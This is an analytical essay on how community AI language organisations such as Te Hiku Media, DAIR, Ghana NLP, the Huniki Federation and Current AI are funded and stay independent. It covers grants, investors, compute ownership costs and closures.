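Electricity is a minor expense for most of these organisations. The electricity to transcribe Te Hiku Media's partly labelled archive would cost less than a day's wages, but a language project needs people for years. Ghana NLP co-founder Paul Azunre says in The Labari Journal's *Paul Azunre Is Building AI for Ghanaian Languages* that the organisation's biggest difficulty is finding the money to pay contributors steadily. Such organisations could get money from governments, foundations, large companies, investors, customers and members, each of which has its own idea of what the money is for.

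### State grants

Te Hiku's NZ$13 million state award for Papa Reo, its language technology programme, is the most secure funding that any of the organisations described here has had. Spread over seven years, it comes to:

NZ$13 million ÷ 7 ≈ NZ$1.86 million a year

The state funding began in 2020, and Papa Reo was the only project based outside a university to win money from that scheme, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). In slides for a 2022 workshop, Te Hiku Media put its total funding at $15 million. If that total includes the state award, about seven-eighths of it came from a single grant.

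That grant is due to run out in about 2027. New Zealand still funds Māori research, but its priorities have changed. *Ara Whaihua successful proposals*, from MBIE, the ministry that also funds Papa Reo, reports that the government chose 19 of 57 proposals in 2026, and that these focus mainly on routes to commercialisation. That focus would suit a pronunciation app better than a speech recogniser for elders born before 1930. It could also conflict with Te Hiku's existing promises, because RNZ shares old recordings with Te Hiku on condition that nobody makes money from the access.

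Te Hiku's radio and news work has separate state funding. Te Māngai Pāho, the agency that funds Māori broadcasting, agreed to pay it up to $850,000 for regional news. The temporary government support behind this funding ended in June 2026, according to The Spinoff's *What is going on with Māori media*. A month earlier, the government had promised Māori broadcasting another $48 million over four years. Te Māngai Pāho (2026) welcomed the money but warned that funding pressures remained. None of this funding pays directly for speech models, but Te Hiku's broadcasts supply much of the speech its models are trained on.

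### Foundations and company gifts

DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million and hoped to earn consulting income later, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). The starting money came from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center (Biometric Update, *Big tech control over AI research*). The MacArthur Foundation has given DAIR another $2.25 million in flexible funding since 2023. One award is $800,000 over 22 months, or about $436,000 a year (MacArthur Foundation, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*).

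Grants like these have few written conditions, but a foundation can decline to renew them. In DAIR's second anniversary post, Gebru said she was confident the institute would one day take a position that upset someone powerful in the non-profit world, and that everyone's job would then be at risk. So far this fear hasn't come true with MacArthur. The foundation still made the $800,000 award in 2025, after DAIR had taken a strong public stand on the war in Gaza by the end of 2023.

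Gebru hoped to try other sources of revenue within two years of that post. She had earlier told Communications of the ACM that DAIR was exploring services it could sell but had no concrete plans. DAIR evidently still needed general operating grants in 2025.

Gifts from large companies can be just as free of formal conditions. Google's gift to the University of Waikato for a Māori voice was unrestricted. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, an average of about $307,000 each, and said they could choose any AI tool or none. This is a generous term, since the foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI. But the fund exists to explore how AI can strengthen the non-profits' work, so a charity that had already decided against AI would have little reason to apply.

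Cloud credits make a project more dependent on its funder than cash does, because the project can spend them only with the company that gave them. For example, a LINGUA Africa team with credits from Microsoft would probably set up its software on Microsoft's cloud. When the credits ran out, the team would have to start paying Microsoft or move everything to another provider.

Gebru told Scientific American that research funding should come from somewhere other than corporations or the military. The Masakhane African Languages Hub works with Google.org and Microsoft, although its director, Chenai Chair, is no less suspicious of their motives. In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), she said that the development world had laughed at African-language AI before the pandemic, and her advice about the sudden interest was to "follow the money". Companies now see a market in African-language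 AI, which makes it easier for the Hub to raise money, but they may spend it elsewhere if the market disappoints.

### Investors, customers and members

Lelapa AI, the South African company behind the isiXhosa dataset, raised $2.5 million from Mozilla Ventures, Atlantica Ventures and private investors including Google's AI chief, according to *Lelapa brings AI talent back to Africa*. Investors usually expect a return, and often get it when someone buys the company. Lelapa's Esethu licence can bind people who use its data, but it can't stop shareholders from selling the company.

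Selling to customers puts the least pressure on an organisation's independence, because customers buy a translation rather than a share of the business. Ghana NLP sells products as well as doing research. More than 100,000 people have used its app, and other start-ups build on its software. But Azunre told The Labari Journal in 2025 that he could not point to any large financial gain from ten years of work.

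Members could pay too, as farmers did when they formed electricity cooperatives. To replace the Papa Reo grant with subscriptions of NZ$5 a month, Te Hiku would need:

NZ$1.86 million ÷ NZ$60 ≈ 31,000 members

Duncan and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of New Zealanders, some 80,000 people, speak Māori with high proficiency. Two in five of them would have to subscribe. The farmers had a stronger reason to pay because they had no electricity, whereas most Māori speakers can already get some help from a free chatbot.

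### What the start-ups say about investors and rivals

Gebru told the AI Now Institute that after Meta released No Language Left Behind (NLLB) in 2022, several potential investors advised small language companies to close. She also said that people at OpenAI and other firms had warned these companies that better models would soon put them out of business, and had urged them to supply data instead, for very little money. Her account is second-hand, based on conversations with Lesan, Ghana NLP and others. She names no investor or employee, and the interview doesn't include OpenAI's account.

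Some of Gebru's account has support. She had already mentioned the advice to Lesan in 2023, closer to the events. In *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre*, Azunre complains of would-be investors "offering to own everything we do for peanuts", on terms that he says nobody would accept in the investors' own countries. His account is first-hand, but it is about people who wanted to own his work, while Gebru was describing firms that wanted data. Hadgu and colleagues also argue that exaggerated claims by large companies took resources away from local start-ups. But Asmelash Teka Hadgu co-founded Lesan and wrote the paper with Azunre and Gebru, so it is not independent support.

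In a magazine article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *This company is building AI for African languages*, Hadgu also blames investors' reluctance on small markets, a lack of political support and poor internet infrastructure. These problems would have put investors off even if Meta had released nothing. Comparing how much money African language companies raised before and after July 2022 would help to separate the two explanations.

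The advice may also have made business sense. Khaya, the translator from Azunre's group, was about level with Google Translate on everyday Twi. An investor could believe this and still decline to invest, because Google Translate is free and few customers will pay much for a product that is about as good.

The companies have also contributed. Azunre welcomes their presence because it attracts investment and builds infrastructure, and Google has given Ghana NLP more than $50,000. Meta published NLLB for anyone to adapt, and African researchers have done so. But Azunre says Meta built NLLB partly on Twi data that Ghana NLP had released openly. If so, Ghana NLP's data helped train the model that investors later treated as a reason to avoid companies like Ghana NLP.

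By 2025 Azunre had become harsher, accusing Meta of using "open source" as a trick to get free work. He argues that well-paid Western developers can afford to contribute in their spare time, but most African developers can't.

### The Huniki Federation

DAIR's answer to the start-ups' problems is the Huniki Federation. Its other members are Lesan, Lelapa, Khaya, Ghana NLP and a company called Algorine. Azunre founded Khaya and co-founded Ghana NLP, so the members are not all independent of one another.

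The federation is meant to serve customers who want more languages than any one start-up can cover. Suppose a bank with branches in Ghana and Ethiopia wants to answer customers in Twi and Amharic. At present it would need separate agreements with Khaya and Lesan, or it could use Google for both. Under DAIR's plan, the bank would connect its software to one interface, which would send the Twi to Khaya's model and the Amharic to Lesan's. The members would stay independent companies but share data and run their models on a small data centre of their own.

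So far, customers can use only the members' own tools. On its website, Huniki offers translation, speech recognition, synthetic voices, custom models, tests of other developers' systems, and machine translation of documents finished by professional editors. It invites interested companies to get in touch. DAIR describes the single interface and the data centre in the future tense, and according to the MacArthur Foundation the federation is still finalising its membership requirements. It already requires members to source their data ethically.

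Pooling customers should help with coverage and sales costs. It helps less with price, because the federation's customers can also use the large companies' tools. Members will have to agree on how to divide the fee when a job uses two companies' models, and on what happens to shared data if a member leaves or is sold. Speakers of the languages have no direct place in the structure DAIR describes, so their influence depends on how each member treats its community.

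The law may also get in the way. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) lists strict data sovereignty laws among the barriers to AI in Africa because they fragment collaboration between countries. Rules that keep Ghanaians' data away from American companies could also keep it off a server shared by Ghanaian and Ethiopian start-ups.

Huniki also has a rival with more political backing. In July 2026 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, launched ATLAS Umoja AI with Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria, Togo and four African technology companies, according to tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* (2026). Like Huniki, ATLAS Umoja AI plans to pool expertise and datasets. Unlike a group of start-ups, governments can open public archives and award contracts, but speakers who distrust their government may prefer the start-ups.

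### Buying computers instead of renting them

DAIR is building its own computing cluster, a small data centre that it could share with other organisations. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that a one-off purchase of $400,000 would buy the equivalent of cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. If DAIR would otherwise have rented the machines around the clock:

$400,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks

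If it needed them only a tenth of the time, it could rent them for about $200,000 a year, and the purchase would take two years to pay back.

Gebru didn't give the number of chips or the rental price, and the result depends heavily on both. Almost $2 million a year is about $228 an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that $400,000 buys 16 top-end chips with their servers, at $25,000 each. DAIR's comparison would then imply a rent of about $14 an hour per chip. The developers of the open model EngGPT2 assumed €2. At $2.50 an hour, renting the same 16 chips for a year would cost:

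16 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $350,000

| Cloud price for a full year | Payback at full use | Payback at a tenth of full use |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, as in DAIR's comparison | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| $350,000, as in the illustration | 14 months | 11 years |

If the chips were cheaper, $400,000 would buy more of them and the two prices would be closer together. DAIR could resolve this by publishing its parts list and the cloud quote.

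Power and staff make ownership more expensive. If electricity and a part-time engineer cost $80,000 a year, DAIR's cluster would save $120,000 a year at a tenth of full use, instead of $200,000. It would pay for itself in a little over three years, within the four years that Ai2, the non-profit behind OLMo, assumes a chip lasts. At the cheaper rental price, the cluster would save $35,000 a year in rent but cost $80,000 to run, so it would never pay for itself.

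Small organisations therefore have more reason to share chips than to own them separately. One small organisation will rarely keep 16 chips busy, but ten that each need them a tenth of the time could keep them busy by taking turns. For the same reason, Huniki's data centre makes more financial sense than a separate cluster for each member.

Organisations may also have reasons to own computers that a cost comparison leaves out. Recordings stay on machines that the community controls, and no provider can raise the rental price. Manouan and colleagues report that African developers face volatile exchange rates and payment systems that don't match those of the cloud companies. A team that earns its income in cedis and pays its cloud bill in dollars can go over budget when the cedi falls, even if it uses no more computing. Buying hardware also requires dollars, but only once every few years.

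### Current AI: large money and independence

Current AI, a non-profit that makes grants for AI in the public interest, has far more money than the organisations described so far. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists as core partners the French government, Google, Salesforce, three American foundations and the AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. France contributed €100 million, about a quarter of the total. The statement gives no figure for Google's contribution.

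Sources describe the $400 million differently, and the difference matters for independence. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, calls it an initial endowment, the launch statement calls it an investment, and The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* refers to commitments. An endowment is money that an institution already holds and invests. At 4%, $400 million would produce $16 million a year, and donors could not take the money back if they disliked a grant. A commitment is a promise to pay, and donors who pay in instalments keep some influence until the last one arrives.

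Current AI wants to raise $2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026 it had commitments of just over $400 million, about the same as it had announced 17 months earlier. To reach the target by early 2030, it would have to raise about $600 million a year. The Next Web reports that Current AI's first grants, in June 2026, totalled $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who previously ran Mozilla's AI strategy, replied that scale was how large companies measured success.

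Current AI's first grants don't look like the choices of an organisation controlled by outside interests. President Macron had presented it partly as a way to develop French and European AI, yet the grants went to other continents. They pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon, and software to audit AI systems. Bdeir says that none of the grantees has fully settled who owns the data.

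Current AI's first large product, the experimental chatbot Alpha Chat, also avoided the backers' models. It runs on Apertus, the Swiss public model. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* says that Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models for openness, governance, data origin and multilingual ability. EPFL helped build Apertus, so it has an interest in that account. The chatbot shows users how much time and energy they have spent, and it doesn't present itself as a person.

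The field is small enough that backers and partners overlap. The launch statement lists Hugging Face and the Japanese company Sakana AI among the supporters. Hugging Face then contributed to Alpha Chat, and Sakana signed an agreement with Current AI to build open models for Japanese and for neglected communities. This is not improper, but an outsider would want to know who chooses partners and who must recuse themselves.

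Big funding may affect the type of project more than it affects the choice of supplier. At the launch Martin Tisné, Current AI's founder, told Kahn that it would support smaller models for specific uses, and that the main shortage was data, not computing. A year and a half later its most visible product was a general chatbot, the kind of system whose purpose Gebru questions. This could have happened without any funder asking for it, because a foundation that hopes to raise $2.5 billion needs something that ministers and donors can try, and a Dholuo speech recogniser is harder to demonstrate to them in Geneva.

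Google's influence on Current AI will be easier to judge when a project Current AI has funded finds a serious fault in a Google product. If the finding is published and the auditors receive a second grant, that would be good evidence of independence.

### What they still depend on

None of this money frees an organisation from its suppliers, but some suppliers could do damage much faster than others.

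A cloud company can close an account immediately, which is a good reason for DAIR to want its own machines. Even Ai2 relies on Google and Nvidia for computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*.

App stores and browsers control how these organisations reach users. Outside Europe, iPhone owners can generally install an app such as Rongo, Te Hiku Media's pronunciation tool, only through Apple's store. In its 2022 slides, Te Hiku objected to Apple's "walled garden", to default browsers and to the habit of signing in through a large platform. One slide shows the string of code that can appear in place of a Māori web address containing a macron. Te Hiku advised other communities to start a radio station but not to store their recordings on free platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

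Relying on outside chips and base models threatens independence more slowly, because an organisation can keep using the ones it already has. Every cluster contains chips from one of a few manufacturers, and the next generation of chips or models may be too expensive or unavailable. Public base models reduce the risk for models, and other developers are starting to use them. Schneier on Security reports that the next version of SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages, will build on Apertus.

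### Closures

Lesan, Ghana NLP, Lelapa and DAIR have all kept going despite advice to give up, but they are a biased sample. Projects that fail in their first year rarely get written about, so published examples can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

The recorded closures are mostly of organisations that support small projects. Many of these projects are not legally charities and use a fiscal sponsor, an established non-profit that receives grants and handles the accounts for them. The Open Collective Foundation (2024), which sponsored many small groups, announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve, and it ended its sponsorship programme that September. Code for Science & Society, which was DAIR's first fiscal sponsor, closed its department of grant-supported programmes in the same year, though it still sponsors other projects. A group can therefore lose its bank account and its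 ability to receive grants even when its donors are happy with it.

Public money has become less dependable since 2025. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. African language projects are vulnerable to aid cuts, because the British and German governments have both supported Masakhane's work. It is hard to say how much the cuts have harmed these projects. The LINGUA Africa grants went ahead in August 2026, as Brittle Paper reported, but a private foundation and two technology companies funded them. If aid keeps shrinking, companies will probably supply a larger share of the remaining funding.

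Some organisations have refused public money because of its new conditions. According to pyOpenSci's *Building Resilience* (2026), the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the programming language most AI software is written in, turned down a large American federal grant because the terms no longer supported its diversity work. The foundation could survive without the money, but a start-up with only one grant could not have turned it down.

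Data can remain available after the organisation that paid for them closes, but somebody has to arrange it. The Lacuna Fund paid for datasets in poorer countries before Masakhane's Hub existed, and Chair told the AI Now Institute that the Hub has been working with the fund to find those datasets and keep them accessible. Open data are fairly easy to keep accessible because anyone may hold a copy. A dataset behind a request form needs a person to read the requests, and if that person's salary stops, nobody can approve or refuse them. Communities that restrict their recordings therefore depend more on lasting institutions than communities that publish theirs, and they need to decide in advance who will take over control of access.
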